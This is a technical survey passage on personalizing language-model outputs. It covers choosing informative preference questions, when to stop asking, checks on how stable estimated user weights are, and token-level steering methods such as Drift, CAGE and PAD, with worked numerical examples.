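To compute the denominator, ID-TAP simulates a win and a loss for the challenger, refits a simple Bradley-Terry ranking of the personas after each, and measures how much more decisive the ranking becomes. A persona that ranks slightly below the champion on little evidence is therefore a better challenger than one that is clearly bad. ID-TAP starts the ranking from choices on similar earlier prompts.

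With simulated users, ID-TAP's final responses had an average win rate of 83.6% against responses that the same model wrote from the user's history without selecting a persona, compared with 79.3% for the best older method. Its choice of challenger contributed little. On three datasets, using a random persona as the challenger lowered the scores only from 0.783 to 0.778, from 0.664 to 0.644 and from 0.629 to 0.618. Collecting the comparisons at random lowered them to 0.615, 0.516 and 0.507. Most of the benefit seems to come from always including the current favorite, which a developer can do without the rest of the method.

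The scores on these three datasets measure word overlap with a reference text, such as a product review the real person wrote. The simulated user chose between responses using the same measure. Under the published formula, it picks a response with an overlap of 0.25 over one with 0.15 only 52% of the time. Ten such choices contain very little information, so it's hard to tell how much ID-TAP learned from them.

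### Questions that people can answer

A question can rank as highly informative and still be useless because the user can't answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 meters per second. If it splits the range in half, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proves that volume removal, a popular rule of this kind, gives its highest score to a question with two identical options.

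They recommend maximizing the expected information instead:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The subtracted term measures the user's own indecision. Suppose a user is equally likely to have weights of (2, 0) or (0, 2). For a pair with d = (0.1, −0.1), the system can't predict the choice, but the user would pick each response about half the time under either set of weights, so the expected information is only 0.007 bits. For d = (2, −2), the choice is just as hard to predict, but a user with either set of weights would pick their preferred response 98% of the time, so the expected information is 0.87 bits. Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions this way led to faster learning in simulations, and that people found the resulting questions about a robot arm easier to answer.

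Zhao and Jun advise asking about near-ties. A near-tie between almost identical responses is a poor question, but one between a terse, cold response and a long, warm one can be excellent, because large differences cancel out only at a particular ratio of weights. Some users will find the two equally good, and forcing them to pick one adds noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore allow the answer "About Equal," and Shenfeld and colleagues let their volunteers choose neither response. The estimator should use these answers. If a user is indifferent between two responses with d = (2, −2), conciseness and warmth probably have similar weights.

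A pair can also be hard to judge when its two responses differ in several qualities at once. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) assigns each question a penalty, which is smaller when one feature differs much more than all the others. For text, this would favor comparing a warmer and a cooler version of the same email over comparing two emails that also differ in length, structure and vocabulary.

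### When to stop

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a threshold, in bits, that reflects the effort of answering it, and stop when no remaining question is expected to provide more information than its threshold. In the running example, a pair with d = (−1, 1) would provide about 0.11 bits after the four choices. If the developer sets the threshold for reading two responses at 0.05 bits, the system should ask. At 0.2 bits, it should look for a pair that would exceed the threshold, and stop if there is none. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* found that this rule stopped at close to the best time in four simulated environments. But Bıyık and colleagues had tuned the threshold on simulated users, and there is no obvious way to express a real person's patience in bits.

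UserAlign's threshold is easier to interpret because it is measured in reward. A threshold of 0.4 means that, under any weights still plausible, no other response in the pool would beat the selected one more than 60% of the time. This depends on eliminating the right weights, so a single wrong answer from the user can make the system stop early with the wrong response.

When the weights will serve many prompts, the developer can apply the behavior-based criterion by sampling the user's typical prompts, generating a few responses to each, and checking which response each plausible set of weights would select. If the sets nearly always select the same response, more questions won't noticeably change the output, even if some weights are still uncertain. If they select different responses to a particular prompt, the two competing responses make a good next question. A limit of about 15 questions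 is still sensible, since the user may lose patience before the selections match.

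## Measuring how far the estimate depends on the sample

Even with well-chosen questions, the estimated weights depend partly on which pairs the user saw, and a different dozen pairs could have produced different weights for the same tastes. The estimate can vary because the user made few choices, because the pairs never differed in some direction, or because another training run learned different reward dimensions. A real change in the user's tastes is a separate problem. A developer can check how stable the estimate is by refitting the weights on part of the choices, computing uncertainty intervals, comparing training runs, and seeing whether the predictions change or only the weights.

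### Refitting on part of the choices

The simplest check leaves out one choice at a time. Drift adds the difference vectors and rescales the sum to length 1, so we can refit the running example by hand:

| Choices used | Sum | Conciseness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Without choice 1 | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Without choice 2 | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Without choice 3 | (2, 4) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
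| Without choice 4 | (5, 2) | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The estimated weight on warmth is twice the weight on conciseness if choice 3 is left out, but only a third of it if choice 2 is left out. The jackknife, a standard formula that turns leave-one-out results into a standard error, gives a standard error of about 32 degrees for the direction of the weights. The estimated direction is 37 degrees, where 0 would mean that the user values only conciseness and 90 only warmth. One standard error either way covers most of that range.

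The bootstrap is a similar check that draws new sets of four choices from the original four, allowing repeats. Drift's rule gives conciseness the larger weight in 55% of the 256 possible draws and warmth the larger weight in 37%, and the two tie in the rest.

With 100 choices in the same proportions as these four, the standard error would shrink to about 6 degrees. But Drift's weights would still be (0.80, 0.60) and would still mispredict every choice like the fourth.

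Drift's results with simulated personas are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues report that its predictions kept becoming more stable after its accuracy leveled off. With 50 examples, its accuracy also varied less than that of an ordinary reward model trained on 500.

### How much BPM's weights vary

Shen and colleagues ran a larger check of this kind on BPM, which averages over plausible weights, using 19 simulated personas. For each persona, they had a language model judge up to 1,000 pairs of responses in both orders and kept only the pairs where it picked the same response both times. They shuffled each persona's choices three times and fitted the weights to the first 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 choices of each shuffle. The reward dimensions and specialized networks stayed the same, so only the choices differed.

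For each pair of shuffles, they then added up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Because each set adds up to one, half of that sum is the share of the total weight that moves between dimensions. The table gives this share, averaged over personas, first for BPM and then for maximum likelihood without a prior.

| Choices | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
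| 25 | 6% vs 50% | 18% vs 80% | 4% vs 70% |
| 100 | 23% vs 40% | 16% vs 49% | 20% vs 41% |
| 500 | 12% vs 14% | 11% vs 17% | 7% vs 8% |

BPM's weights varied less than those from maximum likelihood on all three tasks with up to 100 choices. By 500 choices the gap was small, and for summaries it could be due to chance.

BPM's weights varied less after 10 choices (2 to 5%) than after 500. Ten choices can't provide more information about a person than 500, so the stability must come from the prior, which keeps the weights close to equal when there is little evidence. A system that always returned equal weights would show 0% variation. Low variation therefore suggests a reliable estimate only once the weights have moved away from the prior.

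Real users would probably produce more variation than this, because the researchers dropped pairs where the persona's verdict depended on the order of the two options, whereas a person's inconsistent answers would stay in the data. The figures for 500 choices also understate the variation because each persona had at most 1,000 choices to draw from, so two subsets of 500 share at least half their choices on average.

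### Intervals and their coverage

An interval gives the range of plausible values for a weight. For logistic regression, a quick 90% interval comes from the curvature matrix H that PReF uses to choose questions:

ŵⱼ ± 1.645 √(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ

In the running example with λ = 1, the interval is about −0.4 to 1.6 for conciseness and −0.6 to 1.7 for warmth. The penalty alone would give −1.6 to 1.6 for both. The four choices have narrowed the intervals by 30 to 40%, but both still include zero, so we can't be sure that this user likes warmth.

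A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Nobody knows a real user's true weights, so Shen and colleagues tested the intervals in simulations. They drew true weights and temperatures from BPM's own prior, simulated choices with the Bradley-Terry model, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. The intervals are for each weight divided by the temperature, the ratio that determines the choices.

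| Type of 90% interval | Coverage, 10 choices | Average width | Coverage, 25 choices | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPM | 88.9% | 0.18 | 89.2% | 0.19 |
| BPM's prior alone, ignoring the choices | 89.8% | 0.17 | 89.9% | 0.17 |
| Maximum likelihood with the bootstrap | 53.1% | 11.14 | 61.6% | 8.97 |
| L2-penalized regression with the bootstrap | 72.8% | 0.60 | 80.0% | 0.91 |
| L2-penalized regression with the curvature matrix | 99.9% | 3.05 | 99.7% | 2.81 |

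BPM's coverage is close to 90%, but the prior alone does just as well with slightly narrower intervals. The choices may have shifted BPM's intervals toward the right values, but didn't narrow them. BPM's coverage is good mostly because the simulation drew its users from the prior that BPM assumes. The bootstrap does badly with maximum likelihood, probably because a resample of so few choices is often perfectly separable, which sends the weights to extremes.

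When Shen and colleagues gave BPM a wrong prior, twice as concentrated around equal weights as the one that generated the users, coverage of the weights fell to between 71% and 77%. Noise had less effect. Coverage stayed between 87% and 91% when they reversed 15% of the choices.

Shen and colleagues warn that an average over all the weights can also hide the errors that matter most. In one simulation, a single reward had a weight of 0.8 and the others shared the remaining 0.2. BPM's intervals covered 94 to 97% of the weights on average. But the three tasks have 16, 21 and 29 rewards, so intervals that always missed the large weight and always covered the small ones would cover 94%, 95% and 97% of the weights. BPM's intervals may therefore have missed the large weight in nearly every run.

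### Directions the questions never varied

Refitting without some of the choices can't reveal what the pairs failed to test. Suppose every pair a user saw had a difference vector of (1, 1) or (2, 2). Drift would return (0.71, 0.71) whichever choices we left out, so the weights would look stable. But these pairs can't show how the user trades one quality for the other, because weights of (1.4, 0) would explain the choices equally well.

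A few choices cannot determine the weights on many rewards. Shen and colleagues prove that n choices can directly inform the estimate in at most n directions. With 29 rewards, weights that add up to one can vary in 28 directions, so 10 choices leave at least 18 of them to the prior. Extra choices reduce that number only if their pairs differ in ways that earlier pairs did not.

The curvature matrix shows which directions the pairs measured poorly or not at all. Without the penalty term, its eigenvalue is zero in any direction in which the pairs never differed. In the running example, at the fitted weights, the choices supply 65% of the curvature in the best-measured direction and 51% in the worst, and the penalty supplies the rest. If all the pairs had been (1, 1) or (2, 2), the choices would have supplied no curvature in the direction (−1, 1). PReF's confidence ellipse uses the same matrix,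 but Shenfeld and colleagues can guarantee its coverage only with a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes the ellipse far too large to use as an interval.

The estimate can depend on the sample even when the user sees a varied set of pairs. Shen and colleagues prove that BPM's weights converge as choices accumulate, provided the pairs vary in every direction. But if the user doesn't choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the values the weights converge to depend on which pairs the user saw. Someone who likes answers of about 200 words would seem to value brevity when comparing long answers and to dislike it when comparing very short ones, so two sets of pairs could give stable length weights with opposite signs.

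### Comparing training runs

Learned dimensions add another source of variation, because training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. PReF's initial decomposition and its L2 penalty both reduce this variation. Shenfeld and colleagues tested them by training 10 models on the same data with different seeds. Leaving out the decomposition worsened results for new users the most.

This test measured how well the models performed, not whether they learned the same dimensions. The weights from different runs can't be compared directly, because learned dimensions have no fixed meaning. Suppose one run learns conciseness and warmth, in that order, and gives a user weights of (0.80, 0.60). Another learns coldness (warmth with the sign reversed) and conciseness, and gives the same user (−0.60, 0.80). The two weight vectors are at right angles, as if they belonged to people with unrelated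 tastes, yet they predict the same reward difference for every pair of responses.

A developer should therefore compare runs by their predicted reward differences on a fixed set of pairs. After retraining the dimensions, the developer also has to refit every user's weights, since the old weights may refer to different qualities.

Variation between runs also affects comparisons between methods. The VRF study repeated each test with five seeds that changed the starting parameters and the split of the data. For most methods, accuracy for new PRISM users had a spread of 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, so VRF's lead of 0.8 points over PAL could easily be due to chance.

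### Whether the predictions change

Large changes in the weights may not affect which response scores higher. The table applies three of Drift's estimates from the running example to two new pairs.

| Weights | Predicted difference for d = (1, 1) | Predicted difference for d = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60), all choices | 1.40 | −0.20 |
| (0.93, 0.37), without choice 4 | 1.30 | −0.56 |
| (0.45, 0.89), without choice 3 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

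Which weights the system uses hardly matters for the first pair, but the predicted winner of the second depends on a single choice. The test for when to stop asking questions also works here, with the refits as the plausible sets of weights.

Overlapping dimensions make harmless changes in the weights more likely. Ten of the 29 rewards for radiology summaries measure similarity to a reference text, so weight can move among them without changing the output much. In one of Shen and colleagues' checks, a mixture of maximum-likelihood and equal weights varied more than BPM's weights, but the scores of the resulting summaries varied slightly less.

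Predicted probabilities are easier to check than weights because testing them requires only users' real choices. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for a reward model shared by all users. But on the larger set of Reddit summaries, VRF's gap was slightly worse, at 12.2 points against 11.6 for the shared model.

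Stable weights don't guarantee output that users prefer. After 100 choices on radiology summaries, BPM's weights were much more stable than those of maximum likelihood, but BPM won only 28.4% of the decided comparisons between the two. After 10 choices, the distance between the weights that the adapted version of Spectral Souping inferred from different subsets averaged 1.83 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.07 for BPM, yet BPM won only 32.1% of comparisons with it. The merging method doesn't explain this result, because BPM still won only 27.1% after 100 choices when both merged the networks in the same way. Penalized regression followed by a softmax was more stable than BPM after 100 choices on summaries and stories, but its output lost to BPM's on both.

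More accurate weights may not produce better output either, because the reward they define is only a proxy for what the user wants. For image captions, Shen and colleagues used the inferred weights to score BPM's blend and a set of candidates, including each specialized network on its own. A single network scored higher than the blend in 125 of 126 cases. But for radiology summaries, the highest-scoring candidate after 100 choices had a win rate against an equal blend that was 53.5 points lower than BPM's. A developer therefore has to test stability, accuracy and the user's preference for the output separately.

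### When to fall back on equal or population weights

Equal weights are a reasonable fallback only if most people want more of every dimension, as with most of BPM's rewards. In Drift, equal weights would promote "sycophant," "conspiracy" and "vague" as strongly as "concise." Setting all the weights to zero, which leaves the frozen model unchanged, is safer there, as is using the average weights of earlier users. If the dimensions are learned, the weights being averaged have to come from the same training run.

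Shen and colleagues' results give some idea of how long to rely on a fallback. They mixed maximum-likelihood weights with equal weights and used 100 additional choices per persona to find the proportion that predicted best. After 25 choices, the best share of equal weights was 100% for captions and stories and 70% for summaries. After 100 choices, it was 25% for captions, 60% for stories and 20% for summaries.

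A system can still use the first 25 choices, since BPM's cautious weights already produced better output than equal weights after 10. A gradual transition to the user's own weights seems better than a sudden switch, and a penalty for distance from earlier users' average weights provides one. The weights then fit the user's choices in directions that those choices have tested and stay near the average in the others.

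A developer should use population weights alone when the user has made no choices, or when personal weights estimated from the same number of choices didn't predict better than population weights for earlier users. The user's own choices are too few to test this, since an accuracy measured on 10 choices has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Population weights may well predict better, just as the shared reward model outperformed four of the five personalized methods for new PersonalLLM users in the VRF study.

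If refits give different best responses to a prompt, the system can reduce the guidance strength for that prompt. Averaging the weights from many bootstrap samples has a similar effect. Weights that differ between samples partly cancel, so a user with erratic choices gets smaller weights and weaker steering. This would recover some of the information about the user's consistency that Drift's rescaling discards. If the refits give the same best responses but different weights, the system can still use the weights, but it shouldn't show them to the user as a description of their tastes.

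## Steering each token with a weighted sum of attribute signals

Drift applies a user's weights at each token the frozen model generates. A second, much smaller language model estimates how each attribute would change the choice of the next token, and Drift adds these changes to the frozen model's logits, each scaled by the user's weight for that attribute.

### Drift's decoding loop

Drift starts with an empty response and repeats five steps:

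1. Run the frozen model on the user's prompt and the text so far to get its logits, h_frozen.
2. Run the small model on the same text under a neutral system prompt to get h_neutral.
3. Run the small model again under each attribute prompt, such as the one for an emotional assistant, to get hᵢ.
4. Add the weighted differences: h = h_frozen + (1/β) Σ wᵢ (hᵢ − h_neutral).
5. Turn h into probabilities with softmax, sample a token and append it to the response.

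The loop ends when the sampled token marks the end of the response.

The subtraction in step 4 removes whatever the small model predicts regardless of the attribute. If the small model gives "the" the same probability under every prompt, the difference is zero and the frozen model's logit for that token does not change. This is why a weak model can guide a stronger one. These differences are also the per-token parts of the attribute scores that Drift used to estimate the weights. Like other token-by-token adjustments, this method only approximates the target for whole responses.

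The method works best if an attribute prompt mainly changes the probabilities of the relevant tokens. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B by comparing a prompt that described a "morning" user with one that left the time of day empty. The probabilities shifted most at the word that depended on the time of day, which could be "pancakes" or "spaghetti." Drift's small models have 1 or 2 billion parameters, so their signals may be less precise.

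### One token, two sets of weights

Suppose a shop's chatbot has to refuse a refund request, and the frozen model has three candidates for the first token: "Unfortunately" (A), "No" (B) and "Sorry" (C). The table gives their signals and the resulting probabilities at β = 1.

| Token | Frozen model | Conciseness signal | Warmth signal | With weights (0.80, 0.60) | With weights (0.55, 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
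| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With the first set of weights, B's logit rises by 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 and C's by 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90. This multiplies B's probability by 2.23 and C's by 2.46, giving 0.67 and 0.49, while A stays at 0.50. After division by their total of 1.66, B is the most likely token, at about 0.40. With the second set, the factors are 1.73 and 3.47, and C becomes the most likely, at about 0.41.

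Both sets of weights come from the same four choices in the running example. The first is Drift's sum of difference vectors, and the second is the direction from logistic regression without a penalty. Changing the estimator therefore changed the reply's most likely first word, which affects every word after it.

These two sets of weights have the same length, but regression with a penalty also determines the length of the weights it produces. With λ = 0.1, it gave weights of (1.40, 1.75), which would raise C to 0.62. A developer who replaces Drift's estimator with a regression therefore has to choose β again.

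### How Drift's output compared

Kim and colleagues tested the generated text with ten synthetic personas. GPT-4 scored existing answers as each persona would, and each method received 100 comparisons per persona based on those scores. Two judges, a reward model trained on all of the persona's data and a GPT model, then compared each method's output with the unguided model's. The table gives the range of win rates across both judges and two frozen models, Llama 8B and Gemma 9B.

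| Method | How it uses the comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trains the language model by reinforcement learning against a reward model | 45–48% |
| DPO | Trains the language model directly on the comparisons | 51–53% |
| DPA | Trains a model to follow weights on HelpSteer2's five qualities | 55–56% |
| ARGS | Scores likely next tokens with a small reward model | 50–51% |
| Best-of-N | Writes ten responses and keeps the one a small reward model scores highest | 52–54% |
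| Drift | Adds weighted attribute signals to the logits | 61–63% |

Drift won clearly, but the test doesn't show how much of its lead comes from steering individual tokens. ARGS and best-of-N relied on ordinary reward models trained on the same 100 comparisons, which were too few to train them well. The test didn't include best-of-N with Drift's weights, which would have separated the effect of a better reward from the effect of steering each token. Kim and colleagues claimed in the preprint that Drift significantly outperforms standard training on human feedback, but in the abstract of the conference version they claim only that it performs comparably.

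The Drift paper offers only case studies for real people. One PRISM participant asked about the American Civil War and preferred an answer that acknowledged disagreement over one that stressed its own neutrality. The unguided model offered to give a neutral overview, while the model guided by Drift called the topic sensitive and complex and asked which aspect interested the user. Drift's response fits the participant's earlier choice, but the participant never saw that response.

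Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, reran Drift on choices real people had made between summaries of Reddit posts. They compared it with training a reward model for each user and picking the candidate response that scores highest, and with their own method, EXACT, which adds three attribute words, such as "direct, concise, analytic," to the frozen model's prompt. Given each user's past choices, Gemini 3 Flash judged which response suited that user better. The table shows win rates against the unguided model.

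| Frozen model | Drift | Reward model per user | Attribute words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 64.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3% | 67.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9% | 71.3% | 72.1% |

With ten users and 15 prompts each, these figures have standard errors of about four points, so Drift and the per-user reward models perform about equally well. EXACT's lead over Drift is fairly consistent, but EXACT also chooses different words for different prompts, which may explain part of the lead.

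Drift's weights predicted only 56 to 59% of these users' other choices between summaries, which makes a win rate of 66 to 69% surprisingly high. Steering may create larger differences than those between the stored summaries, so that even rough weights help. The judge's choices may also have reflected something other than the user's taste.

### Guidance strength and oversteering

Kim and colleagues used β = 0.5, which corresponds to a guidance strength of 2. The next table shows the one-token example at different strengths, with Drift's weights fixed at (0.80, 0.60).

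| Guidance strength (1/β) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The user's reward is only 0.1 higher for C than for B. With strong guidance, that difference outweighs the higher probability the frozen model assigns to B, even though the weights are too uncertain for a difference of 0.1 to be reliable.

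Higher entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, is one sign of stronger steering. Drift raised it from about 0.27 to 0.63 bits. If the model were always choosing between two tokens, the more likely token's probability would fall from about 95% to 84%. More variety can be welcome, but it also makes the model more likely to pick unreliable tokens. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, or top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of them. They used top-p with a 90% share. In the two-token case, this would remove the less likely token before steering but not after, so the filter helps least when steering is strong.

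Rare tokens are the most vulnerable. Suppose a slang prompt makes an emoji 1,000 times as probable under the small model. With a weight of 0.5 and β = 0.5, Drift applies that factor in full, so the emoji's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 under the frozen model to about 1 in 11. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the choice to the frozen model's top 50 or so tokens before adding any signals.

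Oversteering can also damage abilities unrelated to the attribute. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of arithmetic to strengthen a single system prompt. They ran one model with the developer's prompt and with a default prompt, then added a multiple of the difference between the two sets of logits to those from the developer's prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on four tests.

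| Strength | Followed formatting instructions | Adopted a persona's views (0 to 1) | Answered questions within its assigned field | Math accuracy when playing a strong student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 0.76 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 0.82 | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 0.87 | 43.9% | 65.5% |

As the strength increased, the persona became steadily more pronounced while other abilities declined. At a strength of 2, all of the five models tested except Llama followed formatting instructions less accurately than they did without the added difference. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a strength between 0.5 and 1. These values don't carry over to Drift, where the attribute prompts never reach the frozen model and the differences come from a smaller one.

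The results also depend on the comparison prompt. In the third test, the model had to play a role such as medical assistant and refuse unrelated questions, but strong guidance made it refuse relevant ones too. When the researchers replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything, Llama answered 97% of relevant questions at a strength of 2 and refused 55% of ordinary unrelated ones, up from 18% without guidance. For Drift, this suggests comparing "emotional" with "unemotional" rather than with a neutral prompt, though nobody seems to have tried it.

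Fluency is less sensitive to steering at moderate strengths. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering toward several overlapping values lowered fluency from 4.16 to about 4.0 on a five-point scale. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested stronger guidance in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5 and 3.6 to 11.2 times as high at a weight of 4. The extra guidance gained little. On a task that required five given keywords, the success rate was 32% without guidance, 65% at a weight of 0.5, and 60% at a weight of 4.

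The same β can also steer some users harder than others. Suppose a user cares about only one quality. If one attribute measures it, Drift gives that attribute a weight of 1. If two identical attributes measure it, each gets 0.71, and together they push 1.41 times as hard. Drift's "emotional" and "empathetic" attributes probably have a milder version of this effect. Steering is weaker for a user whose preferences are spread evenly over all 41 attributes, because Drift keeps only seven of them and the length of the weight vector falls from 1 to 0.41.

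A developer should therefore tune β on several users with different profiles. It makes sense to raise β in small steps, check factual accuracy and instruction-following at each one, and stop before either falls. Scores on the user's own reward usually keep rising past that point, so they can't be used to find the limit.

### An alternative to simple addition

When two attributes favor different tokens, Drift adds their signals. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rule, CAGE, based on an economic model in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interest. The agent is the frozen model, and each party represents one reward dimension. For each candidate token, a party can offer a payment between zero and its weighted reward for that token. If all the parties paid the full amount, the result would be the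 same as adding the signals. However, each party maximizes its expected reward minus its own payment, so it pays less when the other payments already favor the tokens it wants. A solver adjusts the payments until they settle, and repeats this for every token the model generates.

On a safety task, CAGE did far better than adding the logits of separate reward models. Its outputs covered an area of 261 on a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, compared with 111 for addition. Part of this gain may come from stronger guidance, since CAGE amplifies the payments by dividing them by 0.1 and the baseline has no such amplification. But dividing by 0.4 still gave an area of 219, so stronger guidance is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

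The advantage nearly disappeared (7.26 versus 7.17) on a general assistant task with humor as a third dimension. CAGE was worse when the weights covered only harmlessness and humor. It also took 67 seconds per prompt, compared with 22 for addition.

Chen and colleagues set the weights themselves, so their tests don't show how well CAGE handles weights inferred from a few choices. CAGE also requires nonnegative weights, so it can't use the dislikes that Drift records. Simple addition is still the sensible default for personalization, though CAGE may be worth the extra work when two qualities conflict sharply.

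### Cost, tokenizers and access

With seven attributes and the neutral prompt, Drift runs the small model eight times for every token. If the small model has 1 billion parameters and the frozen model 8 billion, these runs take about as much computation as the frozen model, so the total doubles. With Gemma's 2-billion and 9-billion models, the total nearly triples. For a frozen model with 70 billion parameters, a 1-billion-parameter small model would add only about 11%. The eight runs can go through the small model as one batch, so the delay grows less than the computation. Best-of-N with ten responses requires ten full runs of the frozen model.

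EXACT adds less computation because it puts its attribute words in the frozen model's own prompt. Finding the right words for a new prompt takes about 5% of the response time. But a list of words doesn't show how much the user values each attribute, and Yu and colleagues suggest this may be why longer lists bring little benefit. PAD avoids separate runs for each attribute by giving its reward model the preference as text.

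Drift also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Step 4 adds the scores for each token, which is impossible if one model has a single token for "conciseness" and the other splits it in two. The small model therefore usually has to come from the same family as the frozen one. A developer without a suitable small model can run the frozen model under the attribute prompts instead, but with seven attributes, each token would then take eight or nine times as much computation.

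The last requirement is access to the logits for every candidate token at every step. Developers have this access when they run an open model themselves. Companies that host models often return only text, or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

### Reranking when there are no logits

A developer can still use the same weights by choosing among complete responses. The hosted model writes, say, ten drafts, and a small local model computes each draft's attribute scores under the neutral and attribute prompts. The system then shows the user the draft with the highest w · φ. The two models no longer need to share a tokenizer, because the local model scores finished text.

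Always taking the highest score ignores how often the hosted model writes each kind of response. Suppose the three tokens in the example were whole responses, and five of the ten drafts were like A, three like B and two like C. The highest-scoring draft would be C under either set of weights, even though token steering with (0.80, 0.60) favored B. To keep some influence from the hosted model, the system can instead pick a draft at random with probability proportional to exp(w · φ / β). At β = 1 with those weights, this selects A, B and C with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, as in the token example.

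Reranking may also favor long drafts for their length alone, because attribute scores add up over tokens. A draft that averages 0.02 per token scores 2 if it has 100 tokens and 6 if it has 300. Averaging the score per token avoids this, but the developer must then estimate the weights from averages too.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that reranking can match Drift, but their method used a separately trained reward model for each user, and reranking with Drift's own weights still hasn't been tested. Reranking also can only select from the existing drafts. If the hosted model writes a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, ten drafts have only about a 10% chance of including one. Adding the user's strongest attributes to the prompt for half of the drafts would produce a wider range of responses to rerank.

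## Using a reward model that takes the user's preferences as input

Drift and PReF apply a user's weights outside the reward model. A developer can instead give the reward model the preferences as input, as a sentence, a list of weights or a learned vector, and get back a single score for each candidate token. One model can then handle many preferences and learn how they interact, but it is hard to check how the model turns them into scores.

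### How PAD scores a token

PAD, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, starts from a preference in words, such as a request for expert and creative answers. It defines the reward for adding token a to the text so far, s, as

R(p, s, a) = w_p · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) lists the features of token a in context s, and w_p holds the weights for the written preference p. The formula looks like the weighted sum in the earlier sections, but PAD uses a network to compute w_p from the text of p instead of inferring it from the user's choices. If a user asks for expert answers and then keeps choosing simple ones, the weights stay the same until someone rewrites p.

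A token also affects everything the model writes after it, so its immediate reward is not enough to judge it by. PAD therefore uses successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed for tasks whose goals change while the environment stays the same. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected total of each feature from this token to the end of the response. Since the reward is a weighted sum, so is the expected total reward:

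Q(p, s, a) = w_p · ψ(s, a)

Suppose a typical reply starting with "Sorry" scores 1 for conciseness and 3 for warmth, and a typical reply starting with "No" scores 4 and 0.5. With weights of 1 on conciseness and 0.5 on warmth, "No" is worth 4.25 and "Sorry" 2.5. If we swap the weights, "Sorry" is worth 3.5 and "No" 2.5. These forecast scores stay the same when the user's preference changes, so only the weights need updating.

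To learn the features, PAD uses two versions of Llama 3 8B, a copy that it trains (θ) and the original (ref). Each feature is a log-probability, and the loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted log-ratios:

loss = −log σ(w_p · [Σ β log(π̂_θ / π̂_ref) for the chosen response − the same sum for the rejected one])

The training data comes from three datasets with about 225,000 examples in total, and each prompt begins with a written preference. Training has two stages:

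1. Keep w_p fixed and train the copy, so that it learns features that all the preferences share.
2. Freeze the copy and train only a small output layer, or head, that turns the written preference into w_p.

The head outputs 4,096 numbers, far too many to read or adjust by hand.

During decoding, PAD takes the ten tokens that the frozen model finds most probable and picks the one with the highest

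log p_frozen(a) + β w_p · log(π̂_θ(a) / π̂_ref(a))

In this formula, β is the guidance strength because it multiplies the reward. Chen and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose the frozen model gives "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.50 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.20, and their weighted log-ratios for a user who wants warmth are 0 and 1.2. Adding each log-ratio to the natural log of the word's probability gives −0.69 for "Unfortunately" and −0.41 for "Sorry," so PAD outputs "Sorry."

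### Gaps in the derivation

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed why log-ratios can serve as token rewards. Take the model that makes the best trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. For each token, it satisfies

β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) = reward for a + V(text after a) − V(text before a)

where V is the value of the text so far, meaning how much the model can still gain from that point. When we add this up over a response, every V in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the total reward minus V(prompt) remains. Two responses to the same prompt share that last term, so the difference between their summed log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards. That difference is all the Bradley-Terry model needs.

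The cancellation requires probabilities that add up to one after every prefix (the prompt plus the tokens so far). PAD assumes that a weighted sum of log-probabilities is again a log-probability. In general, this is true only after subtracting a constant that depends on the prefix.

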